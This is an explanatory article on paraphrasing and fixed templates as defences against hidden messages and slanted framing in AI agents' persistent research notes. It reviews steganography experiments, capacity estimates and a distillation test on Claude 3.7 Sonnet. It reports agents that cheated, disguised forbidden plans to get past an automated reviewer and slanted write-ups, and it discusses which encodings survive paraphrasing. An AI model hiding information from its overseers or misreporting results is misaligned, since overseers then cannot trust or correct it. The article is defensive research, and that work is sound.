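# Paraphrasing and Fixed Formats as Ways to Strip Hidden Content from AI Research Records

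## What could be hidden in an AI's research notes, and the two proposed remedies

AI systems now run research projects that last for days, and they keep notes on what they tried, how it scored and what to try next. Other AI systems and people later read these notes. Paraphrasing and fixed formats are two proposed ways to remove anything the AI may have hidden in them. With paraphrasing, a second model rewrites each note in other words before anyone relies on it. A fixed format constrains the AI while it writes, requiring it to fill in the same fields in the same way every time, which leaves few free choices to hide anything in. Both ideas are older than language models. Very little of the evidence on them comes from AI research notes. Most of it concerns summaries, medical abstracts, network traffic and the reasoning that models write out before they answer, so applying it to research notes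 takes some guesswork.

### Notes that outlast the session

A *persistent record* is a note, log or memory entry that an AI agent writes while doing research and that AI systems or people read in later sessions. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), published by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an unusually detailed case. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of five Claude agents a small language model with a fault, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and had them search for training methods that reduce it. Each attempt runs in a new session, so the agent learns about its own earlier attempts from a memory file and about the other four agents' attempts from a shared forum and a leaderboard.

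Before it trains anything, the agent also writes a "mini-paper" with prescribed sections, including a title, abstract, data, training configuration and declarations of compliance. The system freezes this text before any result exists and posts it unchanged after scoring, so the agent cannot tailor the explanation to the outcome. The agents produced 1,601 methods, far more than a person could check by rerunning them, so for most of them a human reader must rely on the written record.

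The records seem useful, which is a reason not to solve the problem by simply deleting them. In runs on sycophancy, agents with the forum closed 23.3 per cent of the gap between the model's starting score and a perfect one, compared with 17.1 per cent for agents without it. Chen and colleagues treat this result as suggestive because they ran each condition only once. In an earlier Anthropic project, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents share findings and code in much the same way. They kept the logs outside the agents' workspaces so that no agent could delete them by accident.

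Other research systems keep similar stores. At the start of every round, *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) gives past findings to the agents that direct the work and propose hypotheses. The agent in *Epi* (2026) records reusable lessons and dead ends, including why it abandoned each dead end. *AutoSci* (2026) keeps papers, experiments and reviews in a fixed schema that persists across projects and is eventually used to change the system itself. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes AgentRxiv, a shared preprint server where runs build on reports from earlier runs.

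A line in a shared memory file can last much longer than a slip in a chat, and it reaches every session that loads the file instead of a single reader. A later reader may be a newer and stronger model than the one that wrote the line, able to pick up patterns that no checker could see at the time. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) prompted models to hold unwanted goals and found that goals left in memory could still steer later agents after 100 unrelated sessions and could pass from weaker models to stronger ones. Developers may also use old notes as training data, which gives any hidden content another way to spread.

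### Encoded messages and slanted accounts

*Steganography* means hiding a message inside ordinary-looking text so that only an informed reader finds it, and an *encoded message* is information that an author has hidden in a record this way. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) examines a special case, encoded reasoning, in which a model hides steps of its own thinking in the text it is writing and uses them later in that text. The model does this by choosing between wordings that a user would find equally good, such as "accuracy rose" and "accuracy went up". If author and reader have agreed beforehand on what each phrase stands for, that choice carries one bit. Twenty such choices carry twenty bits, enough to pick out one of about a million prearranged messages.

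*Covert framing* is the use of selection, emphasis or wording to slant a record, so that it steers the reader even though each statement may be true. Unlike an encoded message, which affects only readers who have the key, a slanted account influences anyone who believes it, including people. The slant doesn't have to be planned, since a model that has merely learned to make its results sound good will also slant its notes.

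Some direct evidence shows AI researchers describing their work misleadingly. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and in 8 of those the agent tried to get a forbidden plan past the automated reviewer by disguising it. One agent had built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and decided in its private reasoning to emphasize in the write-up how generic the data was. None of the attempts to trick the reviewer reached the top three of its leaderboard. This behavior is related to the long-term worry but milder, because the agents were trying to deceive a reviewer on the same day rather than a reader months later, and they were not trying very hard to escape notice.

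Whether a remedy can work depends a good deal on where the hidden information is in the text. A *surface signal* is in the wording, order or layout, which can change without changing the meaning. A *content signal* is in what the author says, such as the choice of facts or examples. Encoded messages can use either. If the code is the choice of one dataset over another as an illustration, a rewrite that keeps the note's meaning will also keep the code. Covert framing mixes the two, as when a note uses the wording "as much as 2 points" and leaves out the content about runs that failed.

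### The prisoners and the warden

Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories described the classic version of this problem in 1983. Two accomplices are held in separate prison cells. The warden suspects that they want to plan an escape, so he lets them exchange messages only if he can read everything. They accept because monitored messages are better than none, but they then have to hide their plan in messages that look innocent.

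The case behind the story was arms control. Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson recounts in *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* that the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to put sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report, for example, how many missiles there were but not where they were. The host country needed to be sure that nothing else went out with the readings. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, showed how the host's check could fail. Suppose two different ciphertexts decrypt to the same reading. The host decrypts whichever one arrives and finds the reading it expected, but the receiver can tell the two ciphertexts apart and so gains one bit. Equally good wordings in a research note work the same way, because a checker who looks only at the meaning has no reason to care which wording the author picked.

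A passive warden reads the traffic and raises the alarm if something looks wrong, while an active warden alters it. Anderson gives the example of American postal censors in the Second World War, who deleted the X's that lovers put in their letters, moved the hands of watches and rephrased telegrams. When one censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", the reply was "is father dead or deceased?" The exact word had evidently mattered to somebody, but the censor did not need to know why. The active approach is attractive because it can destroy a message that nobody has found.

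Paraphrasing and fixed formats both belong to the active sort. A paraphraser rewords the text, as the censor did with the telegram. The fixed format follows from another idea in the same paper, where Anderson groups together all texts that mean the same thing and notes that a compression program needs to keep only one representative of each group. If every author has to use that representative, they can no longer choose between equivalent texts. A *canonical format* is a fixed format of this kind, in which the same content is always written the same way.

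Anderson also puts a ceiling on what an author can hide. Take a news agency, which has to give a reasonably truthful version of events. Let M be the set of permitted texts and E the set of permitted ways to encode them, and let H stand for entropy, the average number of bits it takes to single out one item from a set. The hidden information is then at most

H(E) − H(M).

If a format allows exactly one way of writing each account, the two quantities are equal and the ceiling is zero. However, the formula takes the account as given, so it does not count the author's freedom to choose which truthful account to give. Content signals and most covert framing depend on that freedom.

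Even an active warden can close the channel completely only in favourable cases. Anderson gives two conditions that are together sufficient: the warden understands the traffic at least as well as the prisoners do, and the hidden part can be separated cleanly from the visible part, so that he can replace it with noise. If the two parts can't be separated cleanly, he may only be able to reduce the channel's *capacity*, the average number of bits that still reach the intended reader after the defence is applied. Both conditions are problematic for AI research notes. A warden who understands as much as the prisoners may not be trustworthy if he is a copy of the model that wrote the note. Surface signals can be separated from the meaning fairly easily, but a content signal is part of the meaning.

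### From the prison to the AI laboratory

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the safe use of AI systems that might be acting against their developers, applied the idea to language models in 2023. It considered a developer who needs a lot of work from strong models but cannot fully trust them. The developer could keep all outputs and long-term memories in plain language, so that weaker trusted models can read everything and people can read a sample. But the strong models could use steganography to hide information in ordinary papers and code, gradually building up knowledge that nobody wants them to have. Redwood therefore suggested that weaker trusted models rewrite the outputs before other instances of the strong model see them.

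A *paraphraser* is a model that rewrites a text in other words while keeping its meaning. It is a *trusted paraphraser* if its operators judge it unable or unwilling to recognise hidden content and pass it on. Roger and Greenblatt base this trust on the model being too weak to read the hidden information and preserve it. They still expected the quality of the answers to hold up, since rewording an answer is often easier than producing one. In their tests, paraphrasing under the right conditions left at most 3 bits of hidden information per kilobyte of text. The idea of a canonical format starts in the same paper, where the defender's job is to "paraphrase and standardize" the answer. AI researchers already work with fixed forms, such as the schema in *AutoSci* and the mini-papers of Chen and colleagues, but these were designed to make records reusable and legible, not to keep out codes.

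Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025) describes how an unwelcome aim could spread slowly through an AI's long-term memory. A model may behave well on the whole and hold such an aim only now and then. If it writes a persuasive note into memory on one of those occasions, later sessions will read the note, and some may adopt the aim. Aims that involve influencing the future have an advantage here, because a model that holds them has a reason to write such notes. Tests before release would miss the process because the aim is rare or absent at that point, and testers cannot reproduce the long chain of notes that builds up in a real deployment. Long-term memory here includes dedicated memory banks, shared codebases, chat workspaces, and even regular retraining on recent work.

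Redwood Research's 2025 essay lists countermeasures that include separate memory banks, periodic deletion and a monitoring copy of the model that has no access to the memories. Another is to keep the memories in readable text, though Redwood warns that a model might easily use steganography to pass on its goals there. Oddly, the list omits paraphrasing, which Redwood had earlier proposed for this problem. Redwood calls the whole danger speculative and says it knows of no clear example. METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit, reports in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 OpenAI agents left over 70,000 messages and files for each other in July 2026. The example message in the report is in abbreviated English.

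### One note, four versions

An invented note makes the two remedies easier to compare. An AI researcher has lowered the learning rate, which sets how large a step a model takes at each update in training, and has repeated the experiment with different random seeds, which vary the chance elements of a run. An honest note might read:

> I tested whether a lower learning rate in the last phase of training makes the small model more accurate on the arithmetic set, using ten runs with different random seeds. Accuracy rose by 1.5 to 2 points in 3 runs, stayed within 0.3 points of the baseline in 5, and fell by about 1 point in 2. All three good runs used the same machine, and that machine may be the cause. I should repeat the test on other machines before scaling up.

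Here is the same experiment from an author who would like the method to go ahead:

> Lowering the learning rate in the last phase of training looks promising for the small model. On the arithmetic set, accuracy rose by as much as 2 points, and the gain appeared in several runs with different random seeds. Most of the other runs held steady at the baseline. The change takes one line of configuration and adds no training time, so it is easy to adopt. The natural next step is to scale it up and learn which conditions produce the full gain.

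No factual statement in it is false. The total of ten runs has gone, along with the two that got worse and the shared machine. A faithful paraphraser that sees only this slanted version might return:

> Lowering the learning rate late in training seems promising for the small model. Several runs with different random seeds gained accuracy on the arithmetic set, the best by 2 points. Most of the rest matched the baseline. The change is easy to adopt, since it takes one configuration line and doesn't lengthen training. The next step should be a larger trial and a search for the conditions that give the greatest gain.

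Paraphrasing would have removed any code the author had hidden in word choices, such as "promising" over "encouraging" or "held steady" over "did not move". The slant remains because it is part of the meaning, which the paraphraser is supposed to keep.

In a fixed template the experiment looks like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change tested | Learning rate in last phase, lowered |
| Measure | Accuracy, arithmetic set |
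| Runs started / finished | 10 / 10 |
| Runs more than 0.5 points above baseline | 3 |
| Runs within 0.5 points of baseline | 5 |
| Runs more than 0.5 points below baseline | 2 |
| Largest gain / largest loss, in points | 2.0 / 1.0 |
| Next step (repeat, scale up or drop) | Repeat |

The completed form includes the failures that the slanted version left out, and it has no room for "promising". But the counts have to come from the experiment's logs or from an honest author, because a model working only from the slanted prose could not fill in how many runs finished or how many got worse. The template also has no field for the shared machine, so it omits the one remark in the honest note that casts doubt on the three good runs.

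## The 2023 experiment that measured how much hidden information survives paraphrasing

Rewording the invented note would have wiped out a code based on word choice, but before relying on paraphrasing, a laboratory would want to know how much hidden information usually survives it. Roger and Greenblatt were the first to measure this, in an experiment published in October 2023. They hid random messages in a model's answers, had a weaker model rewrite the answers, and counted how many bits a decoder could still recover.

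GPT-4 wrote most of the answers and GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrote them. OpenAI announced the versions used on 13 June 2023. Its list of retiring models, *Deprecations*, gives shutdown dates of September 2024 for that version of GPT-3.5-Turbo and 23 October 2026 for that version of GPT-4. The figures therefore describe models that are several generations old, but the method and the authors' warnings about where it might fail are less dated.

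### Planting messages by hand

In 2023, models did not seem to be hiding information in their reasoning, so researchers had no known case on which to test whether paraphrasing would stop it. Roger and Greenblatt cite earlier research in which models solved maths and logic problems about equally well after their reasoning was reworded, so the models probably did not depend on the exact wording.

The researchers showed that a model can be taught to use a code. They trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to give political answers that agreed with the user. Each user's biography gave only a birth year and whether the user liked or disliked the president elected when they were a certain age, so the model had to work out the election year before it could guess the user's politics. When it answered directly, it matched the user 54 per cent of the time. When it learned to open with one of 18 bland sentences, each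 standing for an election year, it matched 80 per cent of the time, although a reader would see no reasoning about the user. Opening sentences picked at random gave no such benefit. In two of six training runs, the model failed to learn the code properly.

For the main measurement, they wrote the encoders and decoders themselves, as programs that could call a language model as often as they liked. Such programs can share secret keys and do long calculations that a model would struggle to do in the middle of a sentence. If they hide information at least as well as a model could on its own, then whatever survives paraphrasing is an upper limit on what a model could get through. Each test had four steps:

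1. The encoder receives a question and a random string of bits, and writes an answer to the question with the bits hidden in it.
2. The paraphraser rewrites the answer, trying to keep the useful meaning and lose everything else.
3. The decoder, which knows the scheme but not the message, reads the rewritten answer and tries to recover the bits.
4. A judge scores the quality of the answer before and after the rewrite.

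The last step measures answer quality, because otherwise an encoder could hide a great deal in gibberish and a paraphraser could remove everything by returning blank text. Roger and Greenblatt assume that training would eliminate a code that made a model's answers noticeably worse, so they care most about codes that don't reduce quality. The score was how often GPT-4, acting as judge, chose the answer over a reference answer from another model.

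The experiment's questions were 256 general instructions from the AlpacaEval dataset, of the sort people give a chatbot, and 254 maths problems from the AQUA-RAT dataset.

The experiment tested six schemes for hiding information. Two came from watermarking, which nudges a model's word choices so that software can later recognise its text. A third encoded the message in the choice of one of 16 opening sentences, which gives 4 bits, and a fourth used an irrelevant number near the start, which gives 6. For the last two, the experimenters gave the model a 30-bit message and largely let it decide how to hide it. With one prompt, the model mostly turned the message into an invented name or acronym. In the other, the experimenters told it to think up its own scheme first.

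### Why the weaker model does the rewriting

Roger and Greenblatt insist on a paraphraser weaker than the writer because an equally capable one might recognise the code and, if it shared the writer's aims, copy the message into the new text. The operators would then be worse off than before because they would trust the result. GPT-3.5 rewriting GPT-4's text stood in for a future setup in which a weaker, trusted model paraphrases the output of a powerful, suspect one.

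The experiment did not always follow this rule. Those two watermarking schemes need access to the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word, so a small open model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, wrote the answers for them. In those cases, the paraphraser was probably stronger than the model that wrote the answers.

When GPT-3.5 paraphrased GPT-4's answers to the maths problems, the answers kept almost all of GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5. Paraphrasing did better than cruder ways of removing hidden information. In one, GPT-3.5 wrote fresh reasoning and the experimenters attached GPT-4's final answer to it. In another, GPT-3.5 saw GPT-4's final answer as a hint and wrote new reasoning around it. Evidently a model can restate an argument that it could not have come up with, which a laboratory would need if it wanted a trusted older model to process the notes of a newer one.

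How much hidden information the paraphraser removed depended heavily on its instructions. The plain version told GPT-3.5 to change the format and phrasing but keep all the information. The context-aware version also included the original question and told GPT-3.5 to keep only what was relevant to answering it. For example, if an answer about algebra begins by mentioning the chatbot's age, a plain paraphraser keeps the age, but a context-aware one can drop it. In a companion post, Roger and Greenblatt report that the extra context removed substantially more hidden information, especially from schemes that insert irrelevant facts.

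This is awkward to apply to a persistent record, because a research note usually doesn't answer a single question. An archive's operators would have to supply one, perhaps "what would someone need to know to repeat this experiment?" The paraphraser would then have to select what is relevant, and it could easily leave out the shared machine mentioned in the honest note.

### Counting the bits that get through

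If a decoder recovers a message half the time, how much information has got through? Let *n* be the length of the message in bits and *f* the fraction of messages that the decoder recovers perfectly. Roger and Greenblatt estimate the capacity as

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)).

The first term is the amount of information there was to learn. The other two add up to the uncertainty that remains after decoding, assuming that the decoded message is right with probability *f* and that, when it is wrong, the other 2ⁿ − 1 messages are equally likely.

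Take a 4-bit message, such as a choice among 16 opening sentences, and suppose the decoder gets it right half the time. Then

C = 4 − 0.5 × log₂ 2 − 0.5 × log₂ 30 ≈ 4 − 0.5 − 2.45 = 1.05 bits.

When the decoder is right half the time, the formula gives just over 1 bit rather than 2, half of the original 4, because the receiver doesn't know which half of the messages to believe. When the decoder does no better than chance, which is one success in 16, the formula gives exactly zero.

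For long messages, the capacity gets closer to *f* times *n*. A 30-bit message that arrives intact 8 per cent of the time averages about 2 bits per answer, which can mean that eleven answers out of twelve reveal nothing and the twelfth reveals all 30 bits. In an archive of notes, this is quite different from a steady 2 bits per note, because one successful note may be all the author needs.

The formula also underestimates what a cleverer receiver could extract, because it treats a message with a single wrong bit as completely scrambled. Two other estimates that take partly correct messages into account led to similar conclusions. Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *StegoGuard-LM*, a test of defences with newer but small models, also caution that failing to recover a whole message does not prove that nothing leaked. With one kind of code, their decoder still returned 946 bits after rewriting,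 of which 469 were correct. Random guessing would get about as many right, though a better decoder might have found more.

### Two bits per answer, three bits per kilobyte

Several of the schemes in the 2023 experiment carried multiple bits per answer without noticeably harming the answer, but after paraphrasing, capacity was almost always below 2 bits per answer. Only the invented names and the codes that the model devised for itself got more than 1 bit through, and these two schemes also harmed answer quality the most.

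The headline figure of 3 bits per kilobyte is rounded from 2.7, which comes from dividing 2 bits by the length of the maths answers. Roger and Greenblatt put that length at around 750 bytes in their companion post. They also estimated that the choices of content and wording in an average maths answer from Llama 2 amounted to about 521 bits. The 2 bits still available for a hidden message after paraphrasing are less than half a per cent of that total.

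In the paper's conclusion, Roger and Greenblatt give the 3-bit figure under two conditions, context-aware paraphrasing and a penalty for abnormal text. They added the penalty because a paraphraser cannot tell whether an invented name matters, and changing a real name would be an error. In one published example, a made-up town in a short story survived the rewrite unchanged. They had GPT-3.5 score how suspicious each answer looked and penalised answers above a threshold. This dealt with the blatant cases, but a more cautious version of the invented-name scheme avoided the penalty and still got an average of 2 bits past the paraphraser, with slightly lower quality.

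They explain the difficulty with a little arithmetic. Suppose the decoder notices a hidden message of *n* bits with probability *q*, and the paraphraser, independently, notices it with the same probability. The message gets through when the decoder notices it and the paraphraser does not, so the capacity is roughly

nq(1 − q).

If each answer hides a 30-bit message and paraphrasing removes nine in ten of those messages, 2.7 bits per answer still get through, so removing most messages isn't enough when each one is long.

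How much paraphrasing reduced quality depended on the text. On AlpacaEval, it lowered the scores of both GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's answers by 8 per cent, even when they contained no hidden message. On AQUA-RAT, the loss was very small compared with the gap between the two models. However, the AQUA-RAT judge rated only the apparent quality of the reasoning, not whether the final answer was correct, on the grounds that a final answer is too easy to paraphrase.

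That omission is serious for research records, where the final number is often the main result. In one published example, an answer to a question about playing cards multiplied 1/52 by 1/4 and got 1/20. The paraphrase gave 1/208, which is the right product, although the method was wrong in both versions. The paraphraser had corrected the arithmetic and left no sign that it had done so. In a persistent record, the same kind of correction would change a reported result.

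### Rewriting every note

Roger and Greenblatt calculated that, at October 2023 prices, having GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrase everything GPT-4 wrote would add only 5 per cent to the cost. It would also take about 50 per cent longer, because GPT-3.5-Turbo was only twice as fast as GPT-4. That delay is a nuisance in a conversation but hardly matters for notes that nobody will open until the next session.

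A laboratory might still prefer to rewrite only suspicious notes. Dimgba and Williams tested this with 104 short messages, each hidden in a text through its choice of synonyms. Two models with 7 billion parameters wrote the texts, and a 2-billion-parameter model rewrote them. Rewriting every text prevented full recovery of 103 of the 104 messages. A detector tuned to avoid false alarms selected only one of these texts for rewriting, leaving the other 103 messages intact. A more sensitive detector raised the number of disrupted messages to 72, but it also selected 35 of 104 texts with no hidden message.

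The messages in this test were only 1 to 4 bits long, and the texts were ordinary answers, so the exact numbers may not hold for research notes. But the reason for the failure applies to them too. A good code looks like normal writing, so a detector is likely to miss the notes that most need rewriting.

### From one answer to an archive

Three bits per kilobyte sounds negligible. It was close to negligible for the problem the 2023 paper mainly addresses, a model that hides steps of its reasoning from itself to itself within one answer. An archive adds up. Suppose an AI research project leaves behind 10,000 notes of 5 kilobytes each:

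10,000 × 5 KB × 3 bits per KB = 150,000 bits ≈ 19 KB.

Nineteen kilobytes is room for about 3,000 words of plain English, and more if the author compresses them first.

This calculation takes a rate that Roger and Greenblatt measured on short answers and applies it to long technical notes, which may leak more or less. It also assumes that every note comes from an author who uses the same code, and that a reader can collect all the notes and put them in order. If only one note in a hundred contains hidden information, the total falls to 1,500 bits. The rate is an average over failures and successes, so an author who wants a whole message to get through has to repeat it or spread it out so that the reader can fill the gaps. An archive makes this easier because the same author may write thousands of notes and has no deadline.

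The total amount of hidden information may also matter less than the amount one reader can see at a time. In their companion post, Roger and Greenblatt consider a case where 2 bits survive per kilobyte and an AI can read at most 100 kilobytes at once. The AI then sees no more than 200 hidden bits, which they consider low enough to prevent many attacks, such as those that need a complicated explanation of a software bug. In the imagined archive, 100 kilobytes is 20 notes. A model that could load a megabyte would see 3,000 bits at the headline rate of 3 bits per kilobyte. It could try to decode the archive in batches and save what it found, but anything it saved secretly would have to pass through the paraphraser again.

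How many bits are too many depends on what the hidden message is for. The same post suggests training models to do the dangerous task while limiting how many bits they can exchange openly. If they fail with a million bits, for example, a defence that keeps hidden traffic below a million is probably adequate for that task. The authors note an exception. A single bit may be enough for AI systems to coordinate a sudden move against their operators, in which case no plausible reduction in capacity would help.

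### Where the measurement may not hold

The six schemes tested achieved three bits per kilobyte on two sets of questions, but untried schemes might do better, and Roger and Greenblatt describe both their codes and their defences as quite simple. They expected that they had overestimated the danger in some respects. Their programs had secrets agreed in advance and could draw on hundreds of hours of human experimentation, while a model that writes a note in one session may have trouble establishing a shared code with whichever model reads it later. But a very capable model might exploit patterns in language that no human designer had noticed, in which case the supposed upper limit would be too low.

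The researchers also reasoned that a developer would train the paraphraser after fixing the writer's weights, and so could patch any weakness the writer had learned to exploit. They therefore left out attacks that rely on tricking the paraphraser or on finding sentence structures it happens not to change. In a long-running archive, this order could be reversed. New writers would arrive while an old paraphraser stayed in place, and they could learn how it rewrites text from thousands of its past notes.

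The most basic difficulty is that the paraphraser has to be weaker than the writer to be trustworthy, but the weaker it is, the less it can safely change. Roger and Greenblatt describe two ways this goes wrong. In one, the paraphraser understands a text but cannot produce a substitute. If the writer illustrates an abstract idea with a particular example, the choice of example may hold a message, and a weak paraphraser may not think of another that works as well. An extreme case is a large prime number for a cryptographic program. The paraphraser may suspect that the writer chose this prime for a reason, but it cannot simply make up another.

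In other cases, the paraphraser doesn't understand the text well enough to know what it can safely change. Two function calls in a program might work equally well in either order, and their order might encode a bit of hidden information. Only someone who knows the codebase can tell whether swapping them is safe, so a cautious paraphraser leaves them alone. According to the companion post, both problems are likely to grow as the gap in ability between the best writer and the best trusted paraphraser widens.

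Research notes are full of details like these, because a proper report of an experiment includes file names, settings and random seeds that the paraphraser must copy exactly. If the author can freely choose a ten-digit seed, that number alone can hold 33 bits, whereas an entire 5-kilobyte note would carry only 15 at the headline rate. Software could assign the seeds and file names to prevent this, but the author would still choose the examples and decide which findings get a paragraph. Messages hidden in those choices got little attention in 2023, and a 2026 experiment tested them directly.

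Roger and Greenblatt propose penalising text that is hard to paraphrase. The penalty would apply to an unusual example where a standard one exists, or to a prime that does not come from a common cryptographic library. Coding standards could also fix the order of function calls. One reader of the companion post compared this to "nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers", constants that cryptographers take from an obvious source so that nobody can accuse them of picking a convenient value. These rules make the defence partly a fixed format, because they limit the author's choices before the paraphraser sees the text.

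The 2023 paper warned that scientific papers and code might be harder to paraphrase than its test questions and might need reliable standardisation, but left open how well that would work. A persistent record of AI research is more like a scientific paper than an answer to a chatbot question, so the estimate of 150,000 bits could be too low, and the quality loss on real notes could be larger than any the experiment found.

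A later benchmark, *StegoMemory → Agentic Memory Acts as Covert Steganographic Channels* (Mukhopadhyay and Nair, October 2026), found that when agents had successfully hidden a planted string in their text, the string was most often lost when the system wrote that text to memory. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, September 2026) found that rewriting disrupts a code that two models have already established, but that new pairs of models can still learn to communicate covertly when their messages are rewritten from the first exchange.

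## Paraphrasing as a test of whether a model hides anything: Claude 3.7 Sonnet

A laboratory can also use paraphrasing to check whether a model is hiding anything. In the 2023 experiment, the researchers planted hidden messages and measured how much capacity for them remained after paraphrasing. This test instead starts with text that a model wrote for its own use. If the model relies on anything in that text besides the plain meaning, rewording the text without changing that meaning should make it less useful to the model.

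Fabien Roger, co-author of the 2023 paper, ran this test at Anthropic in 2025 on an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Before answering, this model writes out its working in a long *reasoning trace*. The traces look much like a person's working, with false starts and double-checks, but their layout or phrasing might also help the model in ways that readers don't notice. For example, a model might store a bit by choosing between a numbered and a bulleted list, then use that bit a few lines later.

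A model could develop a useful private shorthand by accident during reinforcement learning, in which it attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever came before the right answers. This is more likely if English is a wordy way to store intermediate results.

### Training on rewritten reasoning

Roger took 10,000 traces in which the model had solved maths problems correctly and had an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrase them. He then trained the base model of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from before it learned to reason at length, to produce the paraphrased reasoning. Training one model on text written by another is called *distillation*, and the model that learns is the student. He trained a second student on the original traces.

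The two students did almost equally well on MATH, a standard set of maths problems. Roger's later calculations imply a gap of about 1.4 percentage points. With 1,500 answers per student, each score had a sampling error of about 1 point, so the gap could be mostly chance.

When Roger had the traces paraphrased in separate chunks, which made their style less consistent, accuracy was slightly lower still. He thought this drop was probably real, because it appeared with several base models that all answered the same questions. It might still have a cause other than the loss of hidden content, since an inconsistent style is harder to imitate and Roger had not filtered the chunked traces in the same way as those in the main comparison. There, he discarded the roughly 10 per cent of traces whose length changed by a quarter or more.

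A student model trained on empty traces did poorly, and so did one trained to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. The model therefore needed the reasoning itself and not just more time to compute. Smaller base models scored much lower overall, but again it made little difference whether they learned from originals or paraphrases. Roger also deleted words from the traces at random. Deleting 5 per cent of the words hurt performance slightly and deleting 20 per cent hurt it a lot, but the effect was about the same for original and paraphrased traces. If the originals contained a fragile code, the deletions should have done more damage to them than to the paraphrases, although Roger considered this evidence ambiguous.

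As in the 2023 experiment, the paraphraser alters a result in one of the published examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly finds that the cosecant of 330 degrees is −2, then pauses to double-check. The paraphrase changes this pause to "This is wrong." The error does little harm in a maths trace, since the model checks the result anyway, but in a research note it would retract a correct result.

### A code that changes its alphabet

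One reader of Roger's results objected that paraphrasing might translate a code without breaking it. Suppose a numbered list always comes before an equation and a bulleted list always comes before something else. If the paraphraser always swaps the two kinds of list, the pattern remains, and a student could learn the new version and do just as well as before.

Roger replied that a paraphraser can break the pattern by standardising or randomising. If it always uses bullets, or picks the type of list at random, the type of list no longer gives any information about what follows. His paraphraser had instructions to follow certain standard forms and chose its words with some randomness. He agreed that it was unclear how much of the pattern this had removed.

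He then estimated how much hidden content could have been helping. Let *g* be the gap in accuracy between the two students, and *s* the share of the link between style and meaning that the paraphraser broke. If accuracy falls in proportion to the damage, the hidden content was originally worth

g / s.

After reading the paraphrases, Roger said he would be very surprised if they had broken less than a fifth of the link. With *g* at 1.4 points and *s* at 0.2, the hidden content added at most about 7 percentage points. Written reasoning as a whole added more than 50, so at most about a seventh of its benefit could have come from a code. Roger also said that a gap of 5 points in a future model would worry him a great deal. By the same calculation, hidden content could then account for up to 25 points, or half the benefit.

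The bound depends on a judgement about how thorough the paraphraser was and on the assumption of proportional damage. A code that repeats its signals could lose a fifth of them and still work perfectly. The gap would then be zero, and the calculation would not detect the code. Roger also pointed out that if a small amount of visible reasoning produces most of the gain in accuracy, the rest of the trace could contain more hidden thinking than one would infer from the scores.

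Another reader worried that the paraphraser, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, might have learned the same code and preserved it in its paraphrases. Roger thought this very unlikely but agreed that other paraphrasers would be worth trying. He had already given up on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, because it was very hard to get it to paraphrase long texts. A laboratory looking for a weak and therefore trustworthy paraphraser could run into the same problem.

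### Rewriting while the model is still thinking

Several readers asked why Roger hadn't tested Claude directly. He could have stopped Claude after each paragraph, replaced the paragraph with a paraphrase and let it continue. This would remove a code before Claude could use it, with no student involved.

Roger had tried something like this and found the result hard to interpret. Asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks lowered its accuracy on MATH by 7 per cent, even without paraphrasing. (The match with the 7-point bound is a coincidence.) A model may also do worse because it reads its own thoughts in an unfamiliar style. It then starts to copy that style, and the paraphraser rewrites the copy, so ordinary meaning can be lost over several rounds.

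Training the model to expect paraphrased blocks would make the interruption less strange, but the model might then learn a version of the code that survives paraphrasing. Persistent records avoid some of this problem because a later session reads finished notes, and nobody has to interrupt its thinking.

### Could the student have learned a code?

Distillation only reveals a code if the student can learn it. If neither student learned it, both would score the same, and the test would miss a code the original model was using. Roger later studied whether a student would learn a hidden scheme from this kind of training. In response to the results, a reader asked whether the first test had been too short.

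Roger thought the first experiment had already ruled this out. The student trained on the original traces did nearly as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it would have done much worse if Claude had depended on a code that the student couldn't learn.

The question was reasonable, because other experiments have found that models learn such skills slowly. *All Code, No Thought* (Guo, 2026) reports that even leading models struggle to reason in lesser-known ciphers, although they can reason in well-known ones such as ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. More training examples improved the skill only slowly.

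Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, compared encoded reasoning with hiding a message, which only requires a model to disguise information it already has. On most tasks, models learned message hiding from a few examples in the prompt, from reinforcement learning or from training on worked examples, but they usually learned encoded reasoning only from training on worked examples. Even then, it took 2.4 to 20 times as many training steps as message hiding, and some models never learned it.

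Schulz and colleagues found an exception when the visible task was repetitive and full of arbitrary choices. GPT-5.5 then got 92 per cent of the hidden calculations right, compared with 46 per cent when it had to answer without writing any steps. In February 2026, *NEST* had found only the simplest forms of encoded reasoning, in toy counting tasks, and concluded that agents did not yet need monitoring for it. The GPT-5.5 result casts some doubt on that advice. A research log that lists hundreds of trial runs is also repetitive and may contain many arbitrary choices, though none of these experiments used one.

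A newer paper, *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects*, published by Shiromani and three co-authors on 4 December 2026, proposes testing whether a model is capable of encoded reasoning by measuring transfer, or how learning one task affects performance on another. The result would help developers judge how far to trust the model's written reasoning. Distillation instead tests whether a model's existing traces depend on a code. A model capable of encoded reasoning could still pass Roger's test if it had no reason to use that ability on maths problems.

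### Later Claude models

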